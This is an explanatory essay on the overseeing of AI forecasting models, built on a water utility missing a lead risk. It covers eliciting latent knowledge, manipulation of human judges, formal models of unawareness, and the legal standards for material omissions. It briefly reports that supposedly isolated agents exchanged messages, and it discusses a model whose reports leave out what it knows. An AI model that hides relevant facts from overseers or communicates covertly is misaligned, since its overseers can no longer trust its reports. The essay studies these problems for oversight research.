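The team's original list had no item on lead. The argument implies that the problem can be described in the team's language, but not that anyone has written that description down.

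Broader items help because a question like "Will anyone fall ill because of the water?" covers lead and much else. Christiano and colleagues have in mind broad items such as whether people are alive, healthy and happy. They expect such questions to stay clear as long as things go well, because if it has become hard to say whether people are alive, something has already gone wrong.

But broader items usually need a longer horizon, because they tend to sit further along the chain of causes. Lead can reach the taps within months, while the illness it causes may take years to show. With a two-year horizon, an item on lead might cover the problem while an item on illness might miss it.

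This objection has a good reply if someone planned the harm. Suppose the model forecasts only a few weeks ahead, and the tiny machines do their damage over decades. If the model chose the machines for their effects decades from now, or knows enough to prevent those effects, it must contain some reasoning about them, however abstract. The overseer can then ask for the conclusions of that reasoning in her own terms. Giving the reasoning to computers made of tiny machines would not hide it, because the model would still have to simulate those computers or reason about why they produce the right actions.

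Accidents are different because nobody plans them, so there may be no long-range reasoning about them to ask for. For example, a model might predict that the scale will dissolve next month, because that affects next month's samples, but make no forecast about lead in three years. Most of what a water utility needs to hear about is probably accidental, as it was in Washington.

A listed item can also fail because the model has no separate variable for it. *Is ELK enough?* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) considers plans that put people into a simulation where they see a simulated diamond. A predictor that only has to get their observations right could keep a single diamond variable, which describes the simulated one. "Is the diamond safe?" would then get a yes for every such plan, whatever happened to the physical diamond. The paper claims that such a predictor is possible and somewhat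 more efficient, but not that it is likely. A water model trained to predict official samples might similarly have a variable for lead in the sample bottles and none for lead in the water people drink. The report would then miss the lead in the drinking water even if it included everything the model represented.

### Narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation. A narrow question already means something to the person asking it, and anyone who understood what was happening would find the right answer unambiguous. Ambitious elicitation might also explain new concepts to her, or warn her that something she wouldn't approve of is influencing her decision.

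Narrow questions are mostly about why things look fine. When people look safe on camera, they may be safe, or the camera may be pointing at a video, at actors, or at people with tiny computers now controlling their neurons. The answer doesn't have to explain how this happened. It only has to avoid giving the ordinary explanation when that explanation is false.

Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain influence what he says. Alice, the overseer, asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. "It was random" is an acceptable explanation because she had no further explanation in mind. She then asks for the capital of France, and he says Paris. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, "he learned it in school" is wrong. Alice may not know how memory works, but her explanation assumes that Bob's memory produced the answer, when the machine did.

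This standard can work for concepts that are partly mistaken. Suppose the overseer thinks miasma, or bad air, causes the flu, while the model's explanation involves viruses. If ten guests fall ill with the flu after a party, the correct answer is that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern she uses the word for. If someone poisoned the guests, the correct answer is that there was none. Christiano and colleagues consider such cases too unclear to count against a method, and regard them as a problem for philosophy more than for machine learning. The problem was still open in June 2026, when Friedl and colleagues asked what an honest answer would be if the question concerns a variable that matches nothing in the model's world model. The miasma rule doesn't answer their question, because it covers only words with some real pattern behind them.

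### Questions that stop having answers

In the forum discussion of the release of the report Christiano worked on at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, a reader suggested that in some strange worlds people would have to think further before they could determine what the right answer should be. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, replied that they were setting that problem aside, but that the means could still be beyond human comprehension as long as the outcome was not. A robber might use technology that nobody could explain to the overseer, but the overseer would still understand "the diamond is no longer in the room."

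Mark Xu, a co-author, wanted answers about the diamond however alien the world became, partly because the world may become strange much faster than people can learn to understand it. Christiano added that a world can be ambiguous in some properties and clear in others. If one room is normal and another is crazy, questions about the normal room are still easy. He thought most strange worlds would translate into human terms, but that important parts would be lost and turn into noise, "perhaps very surprising noise".

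Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, accepted the assumption that people judge competently within some set of questions. He objected to assuming it for every question of interest until something goes wrong, because any search for cases where the details of the human picture matter will tend to find them.

This objection matters for a list because the team has to write its items before it knows which strange cases will come up. "Is the diamond in the vault?" is clear until someone grinds the diamond to dust, and then the answer depends on what the owner wanted the diamond for. The post *implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. Safely extending human concepts to new cases seems to require knowledge of human values, and it is unclear where a system trained only on objective questions would have got it. The puzzle largely goes away if the new cases are limited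 to those where the question still has a definite answer, but then any guarantee of safe extension does not cover the diamond dust. For the water team, "lead at the tap" will probably stay clear in almost any future, while "the water is good for people" covers more and may become ambiguous sooner.

Even where answers exist, judgments about familiar cases may not determine them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes a linear translation from the AI's internal features to the human's, so that each human feature is a weighted sum of the AI's. Under that assumption, if the cases that people understand correctly vary enough in their features, judgments about those cases determine the answers for the rest.

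To see what "enough variety" means, suppose the model describes each case by three numbers, for pathogens, by-products and dissolved scale, and harm is a weighted sum of them. If the team has judged the cases (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), it can work out the first two weights. It can't work out the third, however many such cases it judges, because no scale dissolved in any of them. It would need one case with dissolved scale whose harm it understood. So the result is encouraging, but the variety it requires is missing when a new disinfectant does something that no familiar one has done.

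### When a plan looks like chance

Christiano and colleagues accept "it happened by chance" as an answer, where chance means everything that the person asking does not model. They would also accept the answer that something beyond her understanding had happened. As they acknowledge, narrow questions therefore cannot distinguish noise in the environment from a clever plan that works for reasons she doesn't understand. If Alice falls ill, for example, "by chance" is an acceptable answer whether the bacteria drifted in or someone sent them. Narrow questions can still distinguish a case where everyone is dead and the camera shows happy people from one where people are safe for some unknown reason.

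One reply is that a plan with effects people care about should leave a pattern in events that look random. Suppose the machines in Bob's brain raise the probability that he says 7 from 10% to 20%. A single 7 would be almost no evidence. But in a hundred picks, the overseer would expect about ten 7s, with a standard deviation of three, and she would get about twenty. She could conclude that something was wrong with her idea of randomness without knowing anything about the machines.

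This needs repetition, and a city may change its disinfectant only once in decades. Someone also has to think of counting the 7s. Any hundred random numbers look odd in some way after the fact, so a surplus of 7s is convincing only if there was a reason to look for it. The same is true if the machines slightly bias events in people's brains so that they eventually choose to make more paperclips. The model may know about the bias, and "Are these events biased towards paperclips?" is a question in human terms, but someone has to think of paperclips before they can ask it.

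### Changing the judge

The optimistic argument leaves the hard questions to people's future selves. Christiano and colleagues turn this into a procedure for defining an AI's goals. A person uses narrow questions to compare the versions of herself that might exist in 24 hours, and picks the one she would most trust to decide for her. For example, she might prefer the one who got dinner to the one who missed it. That version then picks the next, and so on, until a much wiser delegate can judge long-term consequences that the first person could not have understood. Small errors could add up, but Christiano and colleagues point out that people already run this risk when they choose how to live.

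The procedure has a worse problem if something unreported changes the delegates. In one of the paper's examples, a person watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has chosen in order to maximise the number of paperclips. Five years later she decides that paperclips are great and devotes her time to making them. She can look back over her thinking and find no mistake. In the forum discussion, Xu imagined someone replacing a person with a copy who makes subtly different moral judgments but matches the original in every way people can check. Lead, a cruder example, damages the brain, so the people of a city who drank it for a generation might be worse at judging what had happened to them.

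Christiano and colleagues chose not to use the obvious remedy of asking the model about manipulation directly, because their methods seemed limited to narrow questions and probably could not handle this one. They hoped instead to rely on subtle manipulation being rare by default, since it happens only when someone selects their actions very carefully.

The proposal is to compare many of a person's possible future selves. Before watching anything, the person has no strong preference among, say, a thousand advertisements. Of the thousand selves who might result, 999 think a world full of paperclips would be bad, and the one who saw the advertisement the marketer chose thinks it would be wonderful. The AI should go by what she would conclude on average across the futures that look equally good to her now. She doesn't need to know how the manipulation works, or even that there was any.

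The authors admit several difficulties:

- The AI has to work out what would have happened otherwise. This is relatively easy for its own options, because it has already compared them. It is much harder for the options of a rival, and could remain an open problem even if narrow elicitation were solved.
- Two manipulators may want the same thing. If one fails, the other succeeds, so varying the choices of only one of them makes no difference to what the person ends up believing. Christiano raised this on the forum. He hoped to vary everyone's choices together, but didn't know whether that was realistic.
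- The average can be wrong. Suppose people stay sane only in one kind of atmosphere, and in most others they go mad too slowly for an observer to notice. Averaging over atmospheres would then favour the mad. The authors would override the average in favour of conditions like those people are adapted to, which requires the AI to recognise which changes matter.

In a forum comment, Wei Dai asked why the method wouldn't also filter out good arguments, such as one from a friend. Christiano agreed that it would, because it filters out anything in the environment that significantly changes a person's values unless she specifically wants that influence. If she can't tell whether her friend is helping or manipulating her, the method won't help her find out. She would have to list the influences she welcomes, which is the kind of task the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

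### A shorter list

The argument can still save the team a lot of work. If a hundred chemical processes could put lead into the water, one item on lead covers them all, including any that chemists haven't discovered yet. The overseer can write that item without the model's concepts and doesn't have to add another each time the model learns more chemistry.

But she does need to think of lead. The team's three original items and the missing one were all in human terms.

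## Outcomes the overseer has never considered

The water team could have asked about lead but never thought to. This kind of unawareness is hard to describe with the state spaces used for uncertainty. Adding a catch-all entry to the list doesn't easily make up for it either.

### No entry for lead

An overseer is uncertain about a proposition if she gives it a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and unaware of it if her probabilities do not cover it. The team's probability distribution P assigns a probability to each of the 256 propositions the team can build from its three items. "The scale releases lead" is not one of these, because it is true in part of a cell and false in the rest. The team is therefore unaware of 65,280 of the 65,536 propositions in the sixteen-state space.

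Being unaware of lead release also differs from giving it a probability of 0. Someone who gives it a probability of 0 is certain that the lead will stay in the pipes, but the unaware team has no opinion about that either. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, takes it as an axiom that a person is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its negation. If a colleague remarks that the scale might release lead, this is a new possibility for the unaware overseer, while the uncertain one has already considered it and the certain one disagrees.

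Economists often describe unawareness as a lack of conception, but *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2015) points out that "aware" can also mean attending to something. The water team is unaware of lead release in this second sense, because it has all the concepts it needs but hasn't thought of lead release. P would also have no entry for lead release if the team lacked the concept, and most of what follows applies to both cases.

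A test designed for isolated agents may also have no entry for messages between them. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages.

### The 1998 theorem

A single ordinary state space has been enough so far to describe unawareness, because P can leave some propositions out. It causes a problem when the description must also include what the team knows about its own mind. The team never thinks of lead, so "the team is unaware of lead release" is true in all sixteen states. "The cost is within budget or it isn't" is also true in all sixteen, so the two are the same proposition when propositions are sets of states, and P covers it. The team would then be aware that it is unaware of lead release, but nobody can have that in mind without thinking of lead.

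Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that the problem is general. Let S be the set of all states and ¬E the set of states outside E. K(E) is the set of states in which a person knows E, and U(E), which no longer stands for utility, is the set of states in which she is unaware of E. They impose three axioms, for every event E:

- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). If she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it.
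- **KU introspection:** K(U(E)) = ∅. In no state does she know that she is unaware of E in particular. She may still know that there is something she is unaware of.
- **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

To motivate plausibility, they describe a man who is having a house built and does not foresee that city regulations will rule out his driveway. He does not know that the regulations will rule it out, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know.

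The proof is short. Start with AU introspection, and then apply the second half of plausibility to the event U(E):

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))).

By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of S. This gives

U(E) ⊆ ¬K(S).

So whenever she is unaware of anything, she fails to know S, the proposition that is true in every state. How much damage this does depends on what else one assumes about knowledge, and any one of the following is enough to ruin the model:

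| Further assumption | In symbols | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation: she knows whatever is true in every state | K(S) = S | She is never unaware of anything |
| Monotonicity: she knows whatever follows from something she knows | If E ⊆ F, then K(E) ⊆ K(F) | If she is unaware of anything, she knows nothing |
| Weak necessitation: if she is aware of anything, she knows S | ¬U(E) ⊆ K(S) | If she is unaware of anything, she is unaware of everything and knows nothing |

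Necessitation and monotonicity are strong assumptions, and Dekel and colleagues construct a model without them in which a person is unaware of some events and knows others. The model has three states, a, b and c, and in state c the person knows "a or c" but does not know "a, b or c". They add weak necessitation to exclude such models, arguing that anyone who has a claim in mind should at least know that the claim implies itself.

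The water team knows that the cost is within budget and has never thought of lead. No standard state space that meets these conditions can represent such a team. Dekel and colleagues call a state space standard if every proposition is either true or false in every state, and if whether a person knows a proposition depends only on the set of states where it is true. In such a space, "the scale releases lead or it doesn't" and "the cost is within budget or it isn't" are both true in every state, so they are the same event, S. The team should know the proposition about cost and have no thoughts on the one about lead, but it cannot both know an event and be unaware of it. Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states as both the analyst's description of the world and the agent's. An unaware agent's states should be less complete than the analyst's.

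The 1998 paper's title is categorical, but Fritz and Lederman found a gap in its argument. The proof requires the axioms to hold in every state of the model, including states that only represent what the agent considers possible. For example, to represent a person who does not know it is raining, a modeller includes a dry state, even if the modeller knows it is raining. Similarly, to represent a person who doesn't know that she doesn't know she is unaware of lead, the modeller has to include a state in which she does know she is unaware of lead. That state violates KU introspection, but nobody claims it describes a real person. Fritz and Lederman give a three-state model in which all three axioms hold in the state representing the actual situation, the agent knows S in every state, and she is still unaware of something.

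They then prove their own impossibility result, which doesn't depend on the unreal states. It assumes that anyone aware of an event is aware of its negation, and that anyone aware of "E and F" is aware of both E and F. If a person is aware of some event E, she is also aware of S, the set of all states, because E is the same set as E ∩ S. She is therefore aware of the negation of S, which is the empty set. But the empty set is the same set as ∅ ∩ F for any event F, so she is aware of every event. They avoid this conclusion by denying that awareness of a conjunction always brings awareness of its parts. Holliday denies it too, because the principle sounds right for sentences but fails for sets of states. "By-products exceed the limit" is true in the same states as "by-products exceed the limit, and either by-products exceed the limit or the scale releases lead". The team can think of that event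 under its shorter description without ever having thought of lead.

### Several spaces instead of one

The most widely used answer gives the unaware person a smaller state space of her own. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper 2004; final version 2006) replaces the single state space with a collection of spaces ordered by expressive power. The waterworks would have one space for each subset of the four variables. The richest space has all four variables and sixteen states. The team's space has pathogens, by-products and cost, and eight states. The least expressive space has no variables and one state. A projection maps each space to every less expressive one by deleting variables, so both "yes, yes, yes, lead released" and "yes, yes, yes, scale holds" project to "yes, yes, yes".

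An event starts out as a set of states in one space and also includes every state in a richer space that projects into that set. Its negation consists of the remaining states in the starting space, again with everything that projects to them. This leaves room for states in neither:

| State | Space | "The scale releases lead" |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes, lead released | sixteen states | true |
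| yes, yes, yes, scale holds | sixteen states | false |
| yes, yes, yes | eight states | neither |

The spaces contain 81 states in total. "The scale releases lead" is true in 27 of them and false in 27, and nobody could state it in the other 27.

Suppose the true state is "yes, yes, yes, lead released" and the team has learned the answers to its three questions. The only state it considers possible is "yes, yes, yes", in its own space. The team knows an event if every state it considers possible belongs to that event, so it knows that the cost is within budget. It does not know that the scale releases lead. It also doesn't know that it doesn't know this. The event "the team does not know that the scale releases lead" can only be described using the word "lead", so it does not include the state "yes, yes, yes". Heifetz and colleagues define unawareness as this combination of not knowing something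 and not knowing that you don't know it.

Their model satisfies all three of the 1998 axioms and weak necessitation. The theorem doesn't apply to it because the two tautologies are now different events: "the cost is within budget or it isn't" contains the team's state, but "the scale releases lead or it doesn't" does not. To allow this, the model drops the assumption that every proposition is true or false in every state.

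The model also covers cases where people are unaware of different things. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, a firm is worth 100 Taler. A lawsuit would lower its value by 10, and an innovation would raise it by 10. The owner has thought only of the lawsuit, and the buyer only of the innovation. The owner therefore values the firm at 90 or 100 and the buyer at 100 or 110, so both are glad to trade at 100. Each thinks the other sees the trade as an even exchange. Neither has a false belief about anything they have considered, and it is common knowledge that both are willing to trade. So the water team's satisfaction with a report, however reasonable, is poor evidence that the report covers what matters.

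Defining unawareness through knowledge has a weakness. Holliday describes an investor who is sure he knows that a firm is profitable, when the firm is a fraud. He doesn't know that it is profitable, because it isn't, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he thinks he does. The definition above therefore counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he thinks about it constantly. The water team would be in the same position if it trusted a clean culture from a contaminated bottle. The definition would count the team as unaware of pathogens, even though they are the first item on its list. Holliday therefore represents awareness separately from knowledge. His version keeps descriptions at different levels of detail but slightly weakens the 1998 axioms.

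A more practical limit for oversight is that someone has to specify the richest space, and the team can't, because it would need to have thought of lead already. The projections are also exact translations, like the correspondence map that deletes a variable, so they don't fit an AI system whose categories cut across the overseer's unless a still richer space contains both sets.

Economists still build on these linked structures. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, use linked game trees, in which a player may see only a smaller tree than the one she is in. She can plan for every move in her own tree, but has to extend the plan when she becomes aware of new moves. The water team therefore cannot decide in advance to add orthophosphate if the scale starts to dissolve. Other work in this tradition covers what sellers disclose to buyers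 who are unaware of a defect. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, design payments for people who point out what others have missed.

### An entry called "anything else"

The obvious fix is to add a fourth item to the team's list: "Does anything else important go wrong?" This is compatible with everything above, since KU introspection allows a person to know that she is unaware of something as long as she does not know what it is.

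The team may be able to estimate a probability for the "anything else" entry. Suppose it looks up forty past changes of disinfectant in other cities and finds that three caused serious trouble of a kind nobody had listed beforehand. (The numbers in this part are invented.) The team can then give the entry a probability of three in forty, or 7.5%, without imagining any mechanism. This is better than a list whose probabilities add up to 100% without the entry, because a team that sees 7.5% next to "anything else" may decide to try the new disinfectant in one district first.

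But the entry "anything else goes wrong" does not give the team a probability that the scale will release lead. It also covers the new disinfectant damaging rubber seals or killing the fish in the city aquarium. The team can't divide the 7.5% among these outcomes, so it is as unaware of lead release as before.

The entry also doesn't show how bad the trouble would be. If the unlisted problem is an odd taste that costs the city $100,000 to deal with, a 7.5% chance of it is an expected loss of $7,500. If the problem is lead in thousands of homes, at a cost of $400 million, the expected loss is $30 million. A switch that saves $2 million would be well worth making in the first case and a terrible idea in the second. The team could use the average cost of past surprises, but with only three cases, the average would depend mostly on the worst one.

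The "anything else" entry is also nearly useless for deciding what to test. Someone who suspects that the scale will dissolve can measure lead in the second draw from a house with a lead service pipe, because she knows what reading to expect if she is right. To update on a reading by Bayes' rule, she needs the probability of that reading under each possibility she is comparing. Nobody can say how likely a slight yellow tint in the water is if "anything else" has gone wrong. If the tint is very improbable under every listed possibility, the team has reason to suspect an unlisted one, but it can't calculate how much more likely that has become.

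As an item on a required list, "anything else" raises the further problem of how a grader would judge the answer.

### How much people leave for "all other problems"

People also have to divide probability between an entry for the unlisted and entries they can picture. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this in *Fault Trees* (1978), using a type of diagram with which engineers analyse how complex systems fail. Their fault tree showed reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had seven main branches: insufficient battery charge, faults in the starting, ignition and fuel systems, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". People estimated how many out of a hundred failures belonged to each branch.

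Students who saw the full tree put about 8 failures in a hundred under "all other problems" and 39 under the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Another group saw a tree without those three branches. Their figure for "all other problems" should have been about 47, because that category now had to cover the removed branches, but it was only 14. Most of the missing failures went to the branches that were still visible. Insufficient battery charge, for instance, went up from 26 to 43. "All other problems" grew by a factor of about 1.8, not much more than the battery's 1.6, as if it were another named fault. Experienced mechanics did better, but their "all other problems" still grew by only about half as much as it should have.

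The water team's list resembles the shortened tree, so the result suggests that the team will put too little probability on "anything else" and too much on pathogens and by-products. The mechanics' result is more worrying for oversight because they certainly knew about ignition systems. The experiment measured people's failure to think of things they already knew about. It gives no direct evidence about possibilities that people have no concept of, though there is little reason to expect them to allow more for those.

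The later debate has mostly been about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, start from the same finding, that only some of the probability of removed branches moves to "all other". They test three explanations. The availability explanation is that people judge how likely a category is by how easily they can think of examples, and "all other problems" brings few to mind. The ambiguity explanation is that people reassign the missing faults to other branches, for example by filing a bad starter under the battery. The credibility explanation is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes.

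The explanations call for different corrections. If availability causes the error, the team should estimate "anything else" from the record of past surprises rather than from what comes to mind. If people are reassigning faults, some of the apparent error is a disagreement about labels, which clearer labels would reduce. If people are trusting the author, that is fairly reasonable when an expert drew the diagram, but it would be much less reasonable for the water team to trust a list it wrote itself in an afternoon as much.

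### Revising the numbers after a discovery

Suppose someone finally mentions lead. The team now needs a probability for it, but its old probabilities already add up to 1. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't help, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities a person has already considered.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013). When a person becomes aware of something new, the ratios between the probabilities of her old events should stay the same. Suppose that at most one thing can go wrong, and that the team had put 0.90 on no trouble, 0.06 on too many pathogens and 0.04 on too many by-products. It now adds lead release as a new outcome with a probability of 0.20. The old probabilities shrink in proportion, to 0.72, 0.048 and 0.032, so pathogens are still one and a half times as likely as by-products.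 If the team later learns that the scale will hold, it rules out lead release and raises the other probabilities in proportion, back to 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. This last step is ordinary Bayesian updating, and the rule is called reverse Bayesianism because adding an outcome reverses it.

The new possibility may instead be part of an old one. If the team assigned the 0.90 to "yes, yes, yes" and not to "no trouble", it already included the states in which the scale releases lead. Then the old events keep their probabilities, including 0.06 for pathogens, and the 0.90 splits into 0.20 for lead release and 0.70 for the rest. So the team's new estimate for pathogens is 0.048 or 0.06, depending on what it meant by its old entry, and it may never have decided what it meant.

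The rule is reasonable when the discovery is irrelevant to the old possibilities, but often it is relevant. To understand why the scale would dissolve, the team has to learn that the new disinfectant is a weaker oxidiser, which may also make it worse at killing some microbes. Pathogens should then become more likely relative to by-products, contrary to the rule. A defender can reply that these are two steps, and that the team should first make room for lead release with the ratios fixed and then update on the chemistry in the usual way. This works in principle, but in practice a chemist may convey the new possibility and the evidence in a single sentence, and the team then has no record of what it would have believed after the first step alone.

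If the team had put a probability of 0.075 on a catch-all entry for "anything else", that entry would have included lead release, so the rule for finer divisions would cap the probability of lead release at 0.075 until some evidence came in. But the discovery might reasonably persuade the team that its allowance for surprises had been too small all along. Karni and Vierø extended their theory in 2017 to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine, so it can include such an allowance, but someone still has to choose its size.

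The example assumed a probability of 0.20 for lead release. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine this number. A team that has just learned of the danger has little basis for estimating it, but the model that predicted the release already has an estimate.

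## Relevance judgments that only the model can make

Suppose the model puts the probability that the new disinfectant will release lead at 0.3. The disinfectant is worth $10 million to the city, a release would cost $100 million, and rejecting the disinfectant is worth $0. Without the forecast, the water team would approve the disinfectant because it expects a gain of $10 million. The forecast lowers the expected value of approval to 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −20 million dollars, so the team would reject it. The forecast is therefore decision-relevant, but the team cannot work this out until it has the forecast, so the model has to judge relevance for the team.

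### What a forecast is worth

The value of a piece of information is the expected payoff of the choice a person makes with it, minus the expected payoff of the choice she makes without it. The model's probabilities seem the right ones to use for both expectations, because they reflect more information than the team's. Without the forecast, the team approves, and its expected payoff by the model's probabilities is −20. With the forecast, it rejects and gets 0, so the forecast is worth 20. Knowing for certain whether lead will be released would be worth another 7, because the team could then approve in the 70% of cases where the pipes are safe, for an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10. The team cannot do these calculations itself, because its probabilities don't include the possibility of a lead release.

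Whether a forecast matters also depends on what the team can do about it. If the team can only approve or reject the disinfectant, the forecast changes its choice when the probability is above 0.1, because 0.1 × 100 = 10. Now suppose the city can also approve the disinfectant and add orthophosphate, the pipe-coating chemical that Washington used, and that this costs 3 and reliably prevents a release.

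| Probability of a release | Approve | Approve and add orthophosphate | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −20 | 7 | 0 |

A forecast of 0.05 makes no difference to a team choosing only between approval and rejection, but a team that can also add orthophosphate should do so. The forecast's relevance also depends on the stakes. If few homes had lead pipes and the harm from a release were only 20, approval would have an expected value of +4 even at a probability of 0.3, and a team that could only approve or reject could ignore the forecast.

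Many facts are decision-relevant if the term is read generously, but the value of each can be weighed against the cost of reading it. If each extra item in a report costs the team $10,000 in time and attention, the report should leave out any item worth less than that.

### The circle

To judge whether a fact is relevant, the overseer has to consider what she would do if she knew it, which she can't do without already having the fact. The model has the fact, but its relevance depends on what she is deciding, which options she has, how bad she would find each outcome and what she already knows, and the model can at best estimate these.

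The circle causes less trouble for facts that appear in a report. Given fifty facts about the waterworks, the team could probably pick out the important ones, including the one about lead, but it cannot check the facts that the model left out.

The team can help by describing its decision, which is easier than listing every fact that might bear on it. But the description will also have gaps. A team that has never thought about pipe scale won't mention orthophosphate among its options. If the model considers only the two stated options, it will treat a forecast of 0.05 as irrelevant, even though the team would want to act on it. The model has to judge relevance to the decision the team would face if it knew more, which takes more initiative than most people want from an assistant that selects what they read.

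*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an AI agent to estimate what a person already knows. In the paper's example, a household robot stores a birthday cake on the patio, and its owner asks why. Answering that the cake has to stay cool wouldn't help, because she already knows that. She expected it to be in the fridge, so the useful answer may be that the cake doesn't fit there, or that the patio is colder than she thinks. The robot uses a record of its earlier dealings with her to work out which facts she probably knows, then tells her the fact most likely to be new to her.

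The robot has a large advantage over the water model because its owner has asked a question. Spillner and colleagues assume that people ask for explanations when something surprises them, and three "yes" answers wouldn't surprise anyone. A fact can also be new to someone without mattering to her. For example, the concentration of every ion in the reservoir would be new to the water team.

It is hard to find good studies from 2025 and 2026 of how well language models judge which facts matter to a particular reader. Spillner and colleagues offer a design, mainly for agents that reason with explicit facts and rules. Tests that count how many items from a known list a report mentions don't measure this ability, because the experimenter has already decided which items are relevant. A direct test would give a model a set of facts and a description of someone's decision, and ask it to predict which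 facts would change that person's choice. The experimenter would then check the predictions by giving different readers different facts and comparing their choices.

### Facts that matter only together

Even a model that knows the decision perfectly can misjudge which facts are relevant if it considers them one at a time. Suppose harm occurs exactly when two independent fair coins land differently. Before anyone looks, the chance of harm is one half. If the first coin lands heads, the chance is still one half, because harm depends on whether the second lands tails. Seeing only the second coin also leaves the chance at one half, but seeing both shows whether harm occurs.

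Pipes could behave this way. Suppose one kind of scale dissolves in weakly oxidising water and another kind in strongly oxidising water, and the team considers both kinds of scale and both kinds of water equally likely. With the payoffs above, approval is worth 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40, so the team rejects. Learning only the type of scale or only the type of water doesn't change this. If the team learns both, it can approve in the half of cases where the scale holds, for an expected payoff of 5. The two facts are therefore worth 5 together, although each is worth 0 alone. A filter that checks the file item by item and keeps only what would change the decision by itself will drop both.

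Checking pairs of facts as well would catch this case but not every case. If harm occurs when an odd number of twenty fair coins land heads, knowing any nineteen results still leaves the chance of harm at one half. Twenty facts have 190 pairs but 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, so a model cannot check every subset for a file of realistic size.

The reverse problem arises when two facts duplicate each other. Suppose two laboratory reports both show that the scale will dissolve. A filter might check, for each item in the complete file, whether the team would choose differently without it, and then remove every item that makes no difference. Neither report makes a difference while the other remains, so the filter would remove both.

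Both filters work better on conclusions than on raw facts. A model that has combined the scale and the water chemistry into a forecast about lead can judge that forecast by itself, then report the facts behind it. But if its task was to predict pathogens and cost, it may have had no reason to combine the two facts, and could have both in its files without ever drawing the conclusion.

### How the law leaves relevance to the party who knows

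Managers know things that shareholders don't, doctors know things that patients don't, and businesses know things that their insurers don't. The law has long dealt with this problem, usually by letting the informed party choose what to disclose and letting a court review the choice later.

*TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) concerned the sale of TSC to another company, National, which already owned 34% of it. The two companies had sent shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal, and a shareholder sued over what it left out. A lower court had ruled that a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The US Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers afraid of being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would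 consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available to her.

Under the "total mix" standard, the relevance of an omitted fact depends on what else the statement contains. The proxy statement did not mention that National's president had become chairman of TSC's board. But it did disclose National's stake and that National had nominated five of TSC's ten directors, so the Court would not call the missing fact obviously material. The Court reached the same result whether it considered the omissions about control separately or together. Considering them only separately would miss facts that matter only in combination, as in the example of the two coins.

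The managers judged relevance when they wrote the statement, and a court had to judge it again after the deal had closed. The US Supreme Court acknowledged that even with hindsight, nobody can determine with certainty how shareholders would have voted if they had known more. The test therefore doesn't require proof that the fact would have changed anyone's vote. Courts resolve doubts in the shareholders' favour, partly because management controls what the statement contains.

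A more recent case limits when investors can sue over a company's silence. Macquarie, an infrastructure company, owned a business that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulphur content of shipping fuel at 0.5% from 2020, while this oil typically contained about 3%. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell by about 41%. The US Supreme Court, in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), held that investors could not sue over a pure omission under the main rule against securities fraud. They had to identify a statement that the silence had made misleading. The Court gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake. He tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but not if he says nothing.

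By this standard, the water model's three "yes" answers are a pure omission about lead. If the model had added that the disinfectant suits old pipes, it would have told a half-truth. Companies still have duties to disclose information, but only when somebody has required it. The US securities regulator can act against a company that leaves out a "known trend" its rules require companies to report, and a separate statute covers facts that a registration statement must contain. Macquarie's managers were the first to judge whether the cap was worth reporting. Investors learned what they had missed when the share price later fell, but this did not help them under this rule, because the Court's decision did not depend on how important the missing fact was.

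An overseer could use the distinction by requiring every report to end with a statement that the model knows of nothing else likely to change her decision. If the model then left out what it knew about lead, that statement would be false, which would make the wrongdoing clearer but no easier to detect.

### The doctor who knew what mattered

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a doctor who withheld information because she had correctly judged that it was relevant to her patient. Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not tell her, and the child was injured. The doctor testified that her policy was to withhold the risk because most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was against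 their interests.

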